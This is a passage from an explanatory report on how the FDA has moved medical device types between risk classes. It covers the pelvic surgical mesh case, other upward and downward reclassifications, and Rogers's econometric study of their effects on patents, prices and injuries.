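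The special controls are stronger on testing before sale. A maker must show that, in the intended population, clinicians read images better with the program than without it. The requirements for test data and for warnings about possible failure are much like those for Caption Health's heart software, and the label must also describe the intended users and the training they need. New products still need 510(k) clearance. The device type excludes software that ranks cases by urgency or recommends a diagnosis, which the FDA classifies separately.

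#### Evidence from similar devices

The FDA has relied on similarity in other cases. In 2002 it moved a test that measures the drug tacrolimus down a class, after a petition led it to do the same with a test for a similar drug, cyclosporine. Rogers found that the agency considered one guidance document enough for both tests, because the drugs work in similar ways and doctors manage them similarly.

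Tests for viral hepatitis also moved down in sequence. FDA records show that three product codes for hepatitis C tests moved down in 2021. Hepatitis B tests that detect the virus's proteins, antibodies against it or its genetic material followed in 2025. An earlier move gives the regulator a model for the special controls and some experience of how they work. But it is only indirect evidence about a later device, and their differences can matter as much as their similarities.

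### The cutoff of the 1990s

The FDA spent years moving contact lenses, ECT devices and image analyzers down individually. In 1996 and 1998 it worked much faster by sorting many Class II types at once and lifting the 510(k) requirement for those that seemed least risky. Rogers counts both actions as moves to Class I, although the law behind the 1998 action directed the FDA to list Class II types that no longer needed 510(k) clearance.

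The purpose in 1996 was to free reviewers for riskier products. To choose candidates, the FDA used an internal score called the Device Priority Model. Deaths and injuries raised a type's score, while lower use, greater health benefit and greater effectiveness reduced it. The FDA did not publish its exact cutoff or all of its inputs, so Rogers built an approximation from each type's average number of adverse events per year:

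Score = 0.38 × deaths + 0.30 × serious injuries + 0.12 × less serious injuries

A type with one death, two serious injuries and five less serious ones in an average year would score 0.38 + 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.58. The weights imply a judgment about how to compare harms, since ten less serious injuries (1.20) add slightly more to the score than three deaths (1.14).

Such a score is best at picking out the worst device types. The types in the top tenth scored about four times as high as the type just below them, so almost any sensible weights would have flagged them. Lower scores rest on few events. The types that Rogers studied averaged about half a serious adverse event a year before they moved, so a single report could change a type's position considerably.

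An average also hides trends. A type whose yearly injuries rose from zero to six over several years can have the same average as one whose injuries fell from six to zero, though the first is a much worse candidate for lighter rules. Because lower use reduced the FDA's score, a rarely used device could rank low even if it was dangerous to each patient who received it. The score may still be a sensible way to decide how to use reviewers' time.

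The largest gap concerns products that nobody has made yet. The cutoff measured harm from devices marketed under the 510(k) requirement, but the decision was about devices that would be marketed without it. The FDA had earlier raised the same objection about contact lenses.

The 1998 action dealt with that problem more directly. Besides the internal score, the FDA applied four criteria:

- no reported deaths in earlier years
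- a good understanding of what makes the device safe and effective
- changes to the device that users could easily notice or that were unlikely to add risk
- little chance that a modification would create a new type of device

Only the first criterion is a count of past harm. The last two concern what could go wrong when a maker changes the design without review. A tongue depressor would pass easily because anyone can see what has changed, but a lens made of a new plastic might not, because the wearer cannot see whether the plastic is toxic.

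### What the accepted cases had in common

The devices that the FDA considered individually had all been in use for a long time. The FDA moved soft lenses down 23 years after the first approval, ECT devices after 39 years in Class III, and image analyzers after almost 20 years of regulation. Rogers describes a similar history for vascular embolization devices, which doctors use to block blood vessels. The FDA had the clinical information to write performance standards for them only after long experience.

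Experience with a device was not enough by itself to move it to a lower risk class. Nearly a million Americans wore rigid gas permeable lenses in 1982, but the FDA refused to move the lenses down in 1983. The agency then lacked both public data it would accept and a method it trusted for judging a new lens. By 1994 it had a method, and Congress had removed the need for the public data.

The FDA also moved devices down only for the use with the best evidence, even when the same hardware had other uses. It moved a contact lens down for daytime wear but not for sleeping in, and an ECT machine for severe depression but not for schizophrenia. Narrow boundaries let the agency act without waiting for evidence on every use. They do less to control how a device is used after sale, since a doctor can use it for a purpose its maker never claimed.

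The dates of these moves don't reliably show when the evidence became good enough. Congress set the deadline for the lenses, and the tacrolimus test moved because of a petition about a different drug. Artificial blood vessels moved in 1999, after a 1997 law required the FDA to settle the status of its remaining older Class III devices. The evidence for that move came from many years of clinical use rather than a recent advance.

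## Moving devices up: how harm led to stricter classes

Between 2013 and 2025, the FDA made six decisions to move devices into a stricter class. The best documented concerned surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which weakened muscle and tissue let the bladder, uterus or rectum drop into the vagina. Surgeons can repair a prolapse through the vagina with stitches alone, called native tissue repair, or reinforce the repair with mesh, a thin sheet of plastic or processed animal tissue. The FDA warned about mesh for this use in 2008, moved it from Class II to Class III in 2016 and ended its sale in 2019.

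### Surgical mesh

Surgeons had repaired hernias with mesh since the 1950s, and the FDA put surgical mesh in Class II in 1988. In the 1990s gynecologists began cutting hernia mesh to shape and placing it through the vagina, and manufacturers then designed products for that operation. FDA documents give different dates for the first clearance. *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Surgical Mesh* (2016) dates the earliest clearances for prolapse repair to 1992. *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019), a briefing for expert advisers, lists Boston Scientific's ProteGen sling, in 1996, as the first for vaginal repair. Pre-shaped mesh followed in 2002, and kits with insertion tools in 2004.

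The makers supplied no original clinical studies for these 510(k) clearances. According to FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011), reviewers focused on the strength of the mesh and the safety of its material, which makers tested on the bench or in animals. By 2010 about 300,000 American women a year were having surgery for prolapse. Industry estimates suggest that a third of these operations used mesh and that surgeons placed it through the vagina in three-quarters of those, or about 75,000 a year.

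#### The warning and the panel

From 2005 to 2007 the FDA received more than 1,000 reports of harm from mesh used to treat prolapse or stress urinary incontinence, in which physical activity causes leaks. In October 2008 it warned doctors and patients, but described serious complications as rare. The FDA received another 2,874 reports from 2008 to 2010. Of these, 1,503 concerned prolapse, more than five times the number of prolapse reports in the previous three years. Patients suffered pain, infection and erosion, in which the mesh works its way through the vaginal wall.

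The agency then turned to published research. In 110 studies covering 11,785 women, about 10% had erosion within a year of surgery, and more than half of the women with erosion from permanent synthetic mesh needed an operation to cut out the mesh. In July 2011 the FDA told doctors that serious complications were not rare after all, and that mesh had not clearly produced better results than native tissue repair.

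An expert panel that met that September concluded that nobody had established the safety of mesh, but not that it was too dangerous to use. The panel also found that mesh might work no better than stitches in some parts of the vagina. Its members agreed that special controls would not be enough and that each product needed a clinical comparison with native tissue repair, which only premarket approval (PMA) would require of every maker. They recommended leaving mesh for incontinence, and mesh that surgeons place through the abdomen, in Class II.

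In January 2012 the FDA began ordering mesh manufacturers to study the products they were already selling. It eventually sent 131 orders to 34 manufacturers. Each manufacturer had to compare its mesh with native tissue repair and follow patients for 36 months. Most stopped selling their mesh instead, and by early 2019 only four studies were running, on five products. The orders led manufacturers to take much of the mesh off the market years before the FDA moved it to a stricter class.

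#### The comments and the refusal of a ban

In April 2014, the FDA proposed moving the mesh to Class III. It received about 200 comments and answered them in *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Mesh* (2016). About 70 of the comments came from patients or their relatives, who described perforated organs, chronic pain and repeated surgery. The agency replied that it and the panel had already considered these complications. About 50 comments asked the FDA to also reclassify mesh for uses the proposal did not cover, such as hernia repair.

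One commenter cited 43 reports to argue that newer products caused fewer complications, but 31 were conference abstracts or posters, and only one of the full papers compared mesh with native tissue repair. Another commenter wanted the FDA to treat certain animal-tissue grafts separately. The agency declined because most of the studies were small and looked back at past patients, and because the evidence did not show that the grafts were safer or more effective than synthetic mesh.

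About 50 comments asked for a ban, a recall or a halt to use. To ban a device, the FDA must find that it presents an "unreasonable and substantial risk" or substantial deception. To order a recall, it must find a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. The agency said it lacked the evidence for either, and that mesh might still help some women with severe or recurrent prolapse. To put mesh in Class III, it needed to find only that lighter controls were inadequate and that the risk was *potentially* unreasonable, so it could reclassify mesh on evidence too uncertain to support a ban.

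#### The test of superiority

The move took effect on January 5, 2016, but makers could keep selling their mesh. For a product already on the market, the law sets the deadline for a PMA application at 90 days after the FDA calls for applications or 30 months after the type enters Class III, whichever is later. In this case, the deadline was July 5, 2018. Two commenters had asked the FDA to require applications immediately, but it answered that it had no power to do so. Eight days after the deadline, the agency ordered the last maker of mesh for the rear wall of the vagina to stop sales. Boston Scientific and Coloplast had applied for approval of three products for the front wall, and these stayed on sale during the review.

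In February 2019 a second panel advised the FDA that applications should show mesh to be superior to native tissue repair at 36 months, with comparable safety. The FDA had argued for superiority in its briefing, reasoning that only mesh can erode, so a woman who accepts that risk should get a better repair. The standard was stricter than makers had reason to expect. In 2014 the agency had asked for at least one year of results in an application, with more to follow after approval, though its study orders had required 36 months of follow-up since 2012.

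On April 16, 2019, the FDA rejected all three applications and ordered the companies to stop selling the products immediately. The remaining studies finished later, and the FDA reported Boston Scientific's results in 2021 and Coloplast's in 2022. Both showed that mesh and native tissue repair were similarly safe and effective at 36 months. The products might have passed if they had only needed to be no worse than the alternative, but they were required to be better.

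The makers could fairly object that the trials had found similar safety overall, so the FDA was giving extra weight to one complication. The agency's best reply is that an implant stays in the body for life. The briefing described new erosions in the third year after surgery, and no study in the literature had followed patients beyond six years.

#### The delays

The table shows how long each step took.

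| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First clearances for prolapse repair | 1992 | |
| Public warning | October 20, 2008 | about 16 years |
| Panel recommends Class III | September 8–9, 2011 | 2 years 11 months |
| First study orders | January 3, 2012 | 4 months |
| FDA proposes Class III | April 29, 2014 | 2 years 4 months |
| Final orders | January 5, 2016 | 1 year 8 months |
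| Deadline for PMA applications | July 5, 2018 | 2 years 6 months |
| Order to stop sales, rear wall | July 13, 2018 | 8 days |
| Order to stop sales, front wall | April 16, 2019 | 9 months |

The longest delay came before the FDA warned the public. Even counted from the ProteGen sling in 1996, that delay lasted 12 years. Sales then continued for another ten and a half years.

The delay of four years and four months between the panel meeting and the final orders is the hardest to defend. In 2016 the FDA wrote that it knew of no new information since the meeting that would support a different recommendation. It had updated its review of the research in the meantime, but this only strengthened the case. Congress, not the agency, had set the 30-month period that followed the orders. Public Citizen, a consumer group that had petitioned the FDA in 2011, complains in *Banning sales of surgical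 mesh* that women continued to suffer injuries while makers gathered their evidence.

### Staplers, sunlamps, influenza tests and hips

Surgeons use internal staplers to close tissue inside the body. The FDA had placed them in Class I with general-purpose hand instruments, but in April 2019 it proposed moving them to Class II (FDA, *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers*, 2019). A panel discussed the proposal that May, and the FDA issued the final order in October 2021. It then gave makers another 180 days before it would enforce the new requirements, according to Bariatric News.

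Adverse event reports led the FDA to move surgical staplers into a stricter class. RAPS's *FDA reclassifies surgical staplers, staples after review links devices to injuries* describes a 2019 review that linked staplers to reports of hundreds of deaths and thousands of injuries. The FDA's announcement, reproduced in BioSpace's *FDA Issues Final Order and Guidance on Surgical Staplers and Staples*, put improper use ahead of malfunction as a cause of harm. Special controls on labeling and performance could address both problems.

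For years, few people outside the FDA could have seen the pattern, because the agency let makers report many stapler malfunctions in summary form, outside its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that the public database had received 84 stapler reports in 2016, while makers had sent nearly 10,000 as summaries. A surgeon who searched the public records would have thought the staplers seldom failed. The FDA ended the summary program in 2019 and released the old reports.

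The FDA moved sunlamps from Class I to Class II in 2014 based on a different kind of evidence. Melanoma can appear decades after someone uses a tanning bed, and no doctor can tell which exposure caused it, so injury reports were of little use. Researchers instead compared the tanning histories of people with and without the disease. The World Health Organization's cancer agency pooled such studies and found that people who started indoor tanning before age 35 had about a 75% higher risk of melanoma. In 2009 it placed tanning devices in its highest category of carcinogens. An FDA panel discussed the devices in March 2010, and the agency issued its final order four years later. The order required makers to obtain 510(k) clearance and to warn people under 18 not to use the lamps.

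The FDA moved rapid influenza tests from Class I to Class II in January 2017 because they had performed badly. During the 2009 pandemic, researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tried three of the tests on samples known to contain the new strain, and the tests detected the virus in only 40% to 69% of them. Doctors rarely recognize a false negative as a device failure, just as they rarely recognize one when image software misses a tumor. The FDA set minimum levels of accuracy and required makers to check their tests every year against the strains in circulation, because a test can become less accurate as the virus changes even if the test itself stays the same.

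Metal-on-metal hips were already in Class III and stayed there, but they were among the older types still sold through 510(k) clearance. In February 2016 the FDA called for PMA applications for them for the first time. When the two metal surfaces rub together, they can shed particles that damage the surrounding tissue. National registries in Australia and in England and Wales supplied the decisive evidence because they record both hip replacements and repeat operations. DePuy recalled its ASR hips worldwide in August 2010, after British figures showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed a repeat operation within five years.

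The FDA called for applications 22 years after it had marked these hips as high priority, and it gave their makers only 90 days to apply. The same rule gave mesh makers 30 months from the device's entry into Class III, which meant they had until 2018. That period had already run out for the hips, which had entered Class III long before. Their makers therefore got less time, even though the hips had spent longer in the wrong kind of review.

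### How a flawed design spreads

A 510(k) review compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate, so the review is only as reliable as the evidence on the predicate. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces pelvic mesh back to the ProteGen sling, which makers of later products used as their predicate. The sling's predicate was Mersilene mesh, a polyester hernia product that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor. At each step, a reviewer could correctly find that two products were similar without learning whether either was safe in the vagina.

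The sling also caused mounting complications, and Boston Scientific withdrew it in 1999. A predicate's failure in patients did not automatically reopen the clearances that had relied on it. *Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants* recounts how makers kept winning clearance for meshes descended from the sling. Between 2002 and 2013, the FDA cleared more than 100 submissions for vaginal prolapse repair.

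In its 1999 guidance, the FDA asked mesh makers for data on tensile and burst strength, but not on how the material held up under repeated stress. Little was known at the time about the forces in the pelvic floor, and the agency could hardly write good special controls without knowing which properties mattered.

A stricter first review would not have prevented every injury, because gynecologists were already using hernia mesh for prolapse. But ready-made kits made the operation easier to adopt, and makers needed clearance to market them for prolapse. A requirement for one trial, imposed in 1996 or 2002, would have taken effect before 75,000 women a year were having the operation.

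### What injury reports can't measure

The FDA accepted in its 2019 briefing on mesh that it could not calculate rates of adverse events from the reports, because it did not know with any precision how many people had the device or how many injuries went unreported.

The 2011 figures give a rough idea of the error. The FDA received 1,503 reports on prolapse mesh over three years, or about 500 a year, which implies a complication rate of 0.7% for 75,000 operations a year. But if 10% of those women had erosion within a year, as the published studies suggest, there would have been about 7,500 cases of erosion alone, and the reports would have covered at most about one case in 15. The comparison is crude, since the number of operations varied from year to year and some reports concerned mesh placed through the abdomen. Still, it shows how the agency could call the complications rare in 2008 and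 withdraw that description in 2011.

Trends in reports can also mislead. Reports about mesh for the front wall rose from 705 in 2011 to 3,881 in 2013, even though many makers stopped selling it in between, and then fell to 616 in 2014. The FDA thought its own actions might have caused the rise. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh*, also mentions thousands of patient lawsuits, which would give people another reason to file reports. Many of the 2013 reports may have described injuries from much earlier operations.

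Some injuries are reported under the wrong device. Surgeons insert mesh with special needles and guides, which can pierce an organ or a blood vessel, but reports of these injuries usually name the mesh. The FDA had no product code for the tools, so when it reviewed them, it had to search the mesh reports and assume that the tools had caused any injury during or soon after surgery (FDA's *Obstetrical and Gynecological Devices; Reclassification of Surgical Instrumentation* (2017)). Based on those reports and a review of 207 studies, it moved the tools from Class I to Class II in 2017.

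Device injury reports also don't cover surgery without mesh. If stitches fail and a prolapse returns, there is no implant to blame and so no device injury to report. A regulator that relied only on these reports would see the harm done by mesh but miss the harm done by operating without it. The studies of 2021 and 2022 were valuable because they followed women who had each kind of surgery.

Reports were more useful for identifying what could go wrong. The ten most common problems in the mesh reports all appeared in the published research. From 2008 to 2010, patients and doctors also reported vaginal shrinkage, a complication absent from the previous three years of reports. Such reports are enough to justify a warning or an order for a study, even when they can't show how common the harm is.

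### The case for waiting

A regulator that acts on the first alarm may remove a device that helps people, and early trials gave some evidence that mesh helped. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a trial by Altman and colleagues that compared mesh with native tissue repair of the front vaginal wall in 389 women. After a year, treatment had succeeded in 61% of the mesh group and 35% of the native tissue group, though the mesh group had more complications. A regulator with only that trial as evidence could reasonably have left the choice to patients and surgeons.

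Early harm may also reflect inexperience. The FDA's 2019 briefing cites a study by Eilber (2015) in which 6% of patients whose surgeon did one mesh repair annually needed another operation within a year, compared with 2% or 3% of patients whose surgeons did more. Surgeons who did one repair annually performed more than half of the procedures. Better training might therefore have prevented some injuries without a change of class.

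Products also change while researchers study them. *The international discussion and the new regulations concerning transvaginal mesh implants* points out that most of the meshes in the FDA's 2011 review had since left the market. A maker of a newer, lighter mesh could say that the agency was judging it by older products. But women had already received newer meshes by the time researchers tested them for three years and found no advantage over native tissue repair.

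Boston Scientific warned that the 2019 order would "severely limit treatment options" for the half of American women who will have prolapse during their lives. That overstates the loss, since the FDA estimated in a 2011 paper that only 2% of women develop symptoms, and surgeons could still use stitches or place mesh through the abdomen. If the order harmed anyone, it was most plausibly women whose prolapse had returned after an earlier repair, or whose health ruled out abdominal surgery. Professional societies had recommended in 2017 that surgeons reserve vaginal mesh for such patients. In its briefing, the FDA reported finding little research on recurrent prolapse, so the order may have removed a useful option for these women, but nobody has shown that it did.

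Mini-slings, a smaller kind of mesh for incontinence, are a better example of how waiting for evidence can spare a sound product from a ban. The 2011 panel thought that the makers had not adequately shown the devices to be safe or effective. The FDA left them in Class II and ordered studies. In 2024 it reported that they had worked as well as standard slings over 36 months, with similar rates of complications and repeat surgery.

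The American Urogynecologic Society (AUGS) reported that after the 2011 warning, some insurers and health systems considered or adopted complete restrictions on vaginal mesh for prolapse or incontinence, though the warning had concerned prolapse. In 2018 the United Kingdom paused the use of vaginal mesh for both conditions, and its regulator said the decision was not based on new scientific evidence.

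The argument for waiting is much weaker when the product can stay on sale in a stricter class. Staplers, sunlamps and influenza tests moved only to Class II, where makers could keep selling them by meeting the special controls. Delay would have spared those makers little beyond the cost of compliance. Moving an implant with no good trials up to Class III can end its sales, but the law still allows its use in authorized clinical studies. After the 2018 deadline, a mesh maker without an approved application could still have supplied surgeons in such a study, where data from each patient would have provided some of the missing evidence.

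## What happened after devices were moved down

Moving a device down can reveal some of the hidden harm done by a tier that was too strict. If new makers quickly enter the market after the FDA lowers a device's class, the old rules were probably keeping them out. Rogers collected the FDA's moves down from 1980 to 2015 and measured how patents, new products, prices and injuries changed afterward. In the December 2025 version of the study, moves from Class III to II brought many more products and possibly more injuries. Moves from Class II to I apparently brought lower prices and fewer injuries.

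### How the study compares devices

Patents on medical devices were rising in general, so a simple before-and-after comparison would give a move too much credit. For each type that moved, Rogers picked the two most similar types that had never moved, going by their averages over the previous five years. The estimate is the difference between two changes:

Effect = (change in the moved type) − (average change in its matches)

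Suppose patents for a moved device type rise from 8 to 25 a year, while patents for its matches rise from 8 to 13. Under this method, 12 of the 17 extra patents a year count as an effect of the move.

This comparison works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the move. Nobody can check that directly, but Rogers found no sign that they had been diverging over the previous decade. Makers also found it hard to predict when the FDA would act, so they had little chance to prepare. As a further check, Rogers repeated the analysis with two other comparison groups: devices for similar ailments, and device types that the FDA moved down later.

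The Class III to II results come from 12 device types that the FDA moved on its own initiative. They include daily-wear contact lenses, digital mammography machines, spinal fusion implants and machines that break up kidney stones with shock waves. Rogers separately analyzed moves that companies had petitioned for. The Class II to I results come from the 1996 and 1998 batches, including 56 device types that moved after 1996.

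### From Class III to Class II

Patents and new device submissions rose by 140% to 315%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Before a move, a typical device type had about eight patents and one new product a year. Afterwards, it gained at least 12 more patents and three more products a year than it otherwise would have. The number of firms entering the device business for the first time rose by 600%, from one per device type every 14 years to one about every two years.

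Submissions jumped at once, while patents rose gradually. Some firms evidently had products ready, perhaps already on sale in Europe, and were waiting for a cheaper way into the American market. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for premarket approval (PMA) and $24 million for 510(k) clearance. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced.

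Part of the rise in submissions could reflect a change in paperwork, since makers can modify an approved Class III device through a supplement but need a new 510(k) for a significant change to a Class II device. Rogers limited this problem by counting new brand names instead of raw submissions. The keyword search used to count patents also picks up related drugs and other technologies. When Rogers kept only patents that a language model identified as describing a device, the increase was about a third smaller.

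#### The price fall that disappeared

Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to outpatient procedures in insurance claims: a kidney stone treatment, a spinal fusion operation and a blood test for the drug tacrolimus. Those procedures' prices rose by about 6% relative to others, well within the margin of error.

People still quote a very different result from earlier versions of the study. Using claims from one university hospital system, Rogers reported in February 2023 that prices fell by 40% after devices moved from Class III to Class II. ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), Rogers's own summary for general readers, put the fall at roughly 35%. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the 40% figure. The 2025 version uses claims from employer-sponsored health plans instead and no longer shows a fall. Three procedures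 are too few to show that prices never fall after such a move, but the study no longer supports the 40% figure.

#### A possible rise in injuries

The detailed results of the 2025 version are less reassuring than its abstract, which states that severe adverse events do not increase. A combined count of serious events did not change significantly, but reported hospitalizations rose by about three a year per device type, from a starting level of one every four years. That rise was statistically significant against the matched types and, under an alternative estimation method, against all three comparison groups. Reported deaths may also have risen, by just under one a year, though the statistical support is weaker.

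The rise may partly reflect wider use, since about four times as many new products were arriving each year. Rogers couldn't calculate injuries per use because too few of these device types could be linked to insurance claims, so the study can't show whether the risk to each patient changed.

### From Class II to Class I

The response to these moves was smaller. Patents rose by about 62%, but the difference from the matched types could have been due to chance. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%, which was statistically significant. Nobody can count new products in the same way, because most makers of Class I devices don't have to submit them for review.

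Rogers reports that procedure prices fell by 32%, but the estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. It is based on 15 device types that a language model linked to outpatient procedures. Those 15 share only 12 billing codes, since three are versions of one enzyme test and three are versions of one protein test. One of the codes is for applying hot or cold packs, where the device is presumably a small part of the cost. When Rogers instead used links made by professional medical coders, which covered 48 device types, the estimated fall was about 13%. Prices probably fell, but the estimated size of the fall depends heavily on who linked the devices to procedures.

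The injury results are more surprising. Rogers estimates that hospitalizations were 61% to 71% lower than they would have been without the move, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. The table shows the two kinds of move side by side, using the matched types for comparison.

| Yearly figure per device type | III to II: before | III to II: effect | II to I: before | II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
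| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 (not significant) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 (borderline) | 0.21 | −0.43 (borderline) |

Before they moved, the Class II types had 0.14 reported hospitalizations a year, so the number can't have fallen by 1.77. Reports must have risen for the comparison types and risen much less, if at all, for the types that moved.

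Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, responded to an earlier version of the paper in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”* and offered a likely reason for the general rise. The FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many device types moved to Class I. Before then it held few reports. Two groups of devices with almost no reports will look alike even if one is more dangerous, so the similar trends before the move are weaker evidence than they seem. Fiedler suggested limiting the analysis to kinds of report the database had collected consistently.

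The 2025 version includes a similar check, which found that serious events reported by people other than manufacturers also fell after the moves. Rogers found supporting evidence in recalls, which are hard for a maker to hide. About seven years after the moves, recalls of the affected types began to drop below those of the matched types, eventually by about half. But recall records begin only in 2000, so nobody can compare the two groups before the moves. Patents that mention safety also became more common. Together these checks make it unlikely that the change in reporting explains the whole improvement, though it could still have distorted the percentages.

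### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers's first explanation for why devices became safer after the FDA stopped reviewing them is legal liability. In the early 1990s, American courts often held that 510(k) clearance protected a maker from injury claims under state law. A maker whose device moved to Class I lost that defense and so had more reason to prevent injuries. The review may also have done little for safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, judged that 510(k) clearance was not enough to assure safety.

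If lawsuits are the cause, large companies should respond most. A small company facing huge damages can go bankrupt and leave much of them unpaid, while a large one has assets that a court can take. Rogers found this pattern. After the moves, the chance that a large firm patented at least one safety improvement rose by more than 150%. Smaller firms responded less, and serious events involving their devices fell less.

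In 2015 the FDA lifted the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 additional device types. Most of their makers were already exposed to lawsuits. Many new firms filed patents afterward, but serious events and recalls did not change significantly.

That result also bears on a rival explanation, that innovation itself makes devices safer. Marginal Revolution's *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on an economics blog, argues that requiring devices to match an older product for 510(k) clearance discourages makers from using newer and safer technology. If freedom to innovate were enough, safety should have improved after 2015 too. But Rogers's injury data end in 2019, and the larger decline after the 1990s moves took five to seven years to appear. The recall data for the 2015 group cover up to eight years, which is barely long enough.

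Timing is also a problem for the liability explanation. In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened Class II devices' protection from lawsuits in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. According to conference slides by Rogers, only Class III devices were protected from then on. If so, device types that moved down in 1998 had little protection left to lose, and lawsuits should explain little of any improvement in them. Separate results for the 1996 and 1998 batches would test this. Lawsuits remain a plausible cause, and the difference between large and small firms is evidence for them, but the case is less clear than the 2015 comparison suggests.

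### Maturity, and the ages of 30 and 63

Rogers's second explanation is that older device types are safer to move down. When a type is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a review before sale may catch some of them. Once makers and the FDA understand the failures and have written standards to prevent them, the review adds less.

To test this, Rogers calculated each device type's age when it was moved down, counting from its earliest known study, patent or FDA submission. Rogers measured safety by the share of adverse event reports that described a serious event, which depends less on how many people use the device than a raw count does. Rogers then fitted a straight line relating a type's age to the change in that share after the move.

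After moves from Class III to II, the share of serious events tended to rise in device types younger than about 30 years and fall in older ones. For moves from Class II to I, the dividing age was about 63 years. More than 80% of today's Class III types are over 30 years old, and a quarter of Class II types are over 63, so Rogers sees many candidates for a lower class.

Both ages are imprecise, and the study gives no margin of error for either. The 30-year figure comes from a calculation that estimates seven coefficients from only 25 device types, including ones that moved after a petition. The 63-year figure draws on 293 types, but its line is nearly flat, so a change of 0.3 percentage points in the predicted effect would move that age by ten years. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share, the link with age for these 293 types was statistically indistinguishable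 from zero.

Some of the ages are also estimates. For Class II devices, Rogers asked a language model when each type was introduced. On a test set of 25 other types, the model's dates correlated at 0.76 with dates Rogers had researched by hand. That is good enough to separate old types from new ones, but not to support a cutoff at a particular year.

The 63-year figure is also hard to reconcile with the large fall in hospitalizations. Most Class II device types are still less than 63 years old, so the line implies that safety should have worsened in many of the types that moved in the 1990s. Both results can be true, because the share of reports that are serious can rise while the number of serious reports falls. In that case, whether a move looks safe depends on which measure is used.

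The general idea is more believable than the numbers. It fits what the FDA did with contact lenses and image analyzers, which it waited decades to move down. But a device's age is only a proxy for how much is known about it. Faults may show up within five years if millions of people use the device, and may take much longer if few do. This difference matters even more for AI models, which developers replace long before they are 30 years old.

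### Devices that the FDA did not move

The FDA chose to move types that it considered relatively safe. Rogers accepts that the results therefore apply to lower-risk types within each class. None of the 12 types that moved from Class III to II supports life, so the study offers little guidance on what would happen if the FDA moved pacemakers, even though they are well over 30 years old.

Fiedler considers the Class III to II results "likely not readily generalizable" for this reason. For the Class II to I moves, he worries that the FDA may have known something about the matched types that the injury counts don't show. If the types were so similar, it is unclear why the FDA had put the matched ones in a different class or left them where they were. He finds it somewhat reassuring that the results were similar for moved types with higher and lower injury rates. A randomized trial would largely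 solve the selection problem, and ProMarket proposes that the FDA run pilots that randomly assign which rules apply.

The estimates of overall benefit are even less certain. The 2023 version put the yearly gain from a Class II to I move at more than $22 million per device type, and the 2025 version puts it at about $53 million. Nearly all of the newer figure is the value of extra patents, which Rogers estimated from how companies' share prices moved when the patents were issued. Rogers counted only a fifth of that value as a gain to society, assuming the rest came at competitors' expense. Fiedler questions whether a fifth is right and whether the cost of the research should also be subtracted. For moves from Class III to II, the 2025 version estimates a patent benefit of $32 million and harm of $10.9 million, almost all of it from a possible extra death each year. The estimate for deaths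 alone ranges from a saving of $3 million to a cost of $24 million.

### Recalls under the two kinds of review

Other researchers have compared how often devices are recalled after each of the FDA's two main kinds of review. In early work, the lighter review, known as 510(k), appeared to perform worse. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, describes a study of 113 of the most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. In 71% of them the device had 510(k) clearance, and in another 7% it was exempt from review.

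Those percentages are misleading without the number of devices on the market. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, followed all 28,556 devices that received 510(k) clearance or premarket approval from 2008 to 2017. Cleared devices made up 97% of those recalled, but also 99% of the total. After allowing for time on the market, approved devices had 2.7 times the risk of a recall that cleared devices had, and 7.3 times the risk of the most serious kind. Within nine years, makers recalled about 32% of the approved devices and 13% of the cleared ones.

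Recall rates depend heavily on how researchers count devices. A maker can change an approved device many times through supplements, and the FDA lists any resulting recall under the original approval. Dubin and colleagues counted each original approval once, so a single entry can cover dozens of versions, any of which could be recalled. They suspect that some earlier studies counted every supplement as a separate device, which would make approved devices look safer. One of those studies included nearly 6,000 approved devices over nine years, while Dubin and colleagues counted 310 over ten.

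Even a perfect count of recalls wouldn't show which review works better, because the FDA requires premarket approval for the most dangerous devices, which should have more recalls however good the review is. The FDA also watches these devices more closely after sale and may find more of their faults. Recall rates vary widely under the lighter 510(k) review too. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, found recalls for 6.2% of cleared plastic surgery devices, while Dubin and colleagues found them for 16% of radiology devices, nearly all of which had 510(k) clearance. Rogers's approach is more useful to a regulator deciding whether to move a device type, because it follows the same types before and after the rules changed.

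### The missing evidence on moves up

None of these studies measures the effects of moving a device type up. In *Research Statement*, Rogers describes plans to use an economic model to simulate how tighter entry rules would affect prices and device use, instead of observing a real tightening.

The effects of moving device types down are a poor guide to the effects of moving them up. The FDA moves types up after evidence of harm or poor performance, so they differ from the types it moves down. Firms that have already built factories and won customers may also stay in a market that they wouldn't have entered under the stricter rules. The six upward decisions from 2013 to 2025 are too few and varied for Rogers's method to be easily applied. The trials of vaginal mesh suggest that most patients lost little when it left the market, but they can't show whether the stricter class also discouraged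 anyone from developing a better mesh.

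## How the European Union reclassifies devices by rewriting its rules

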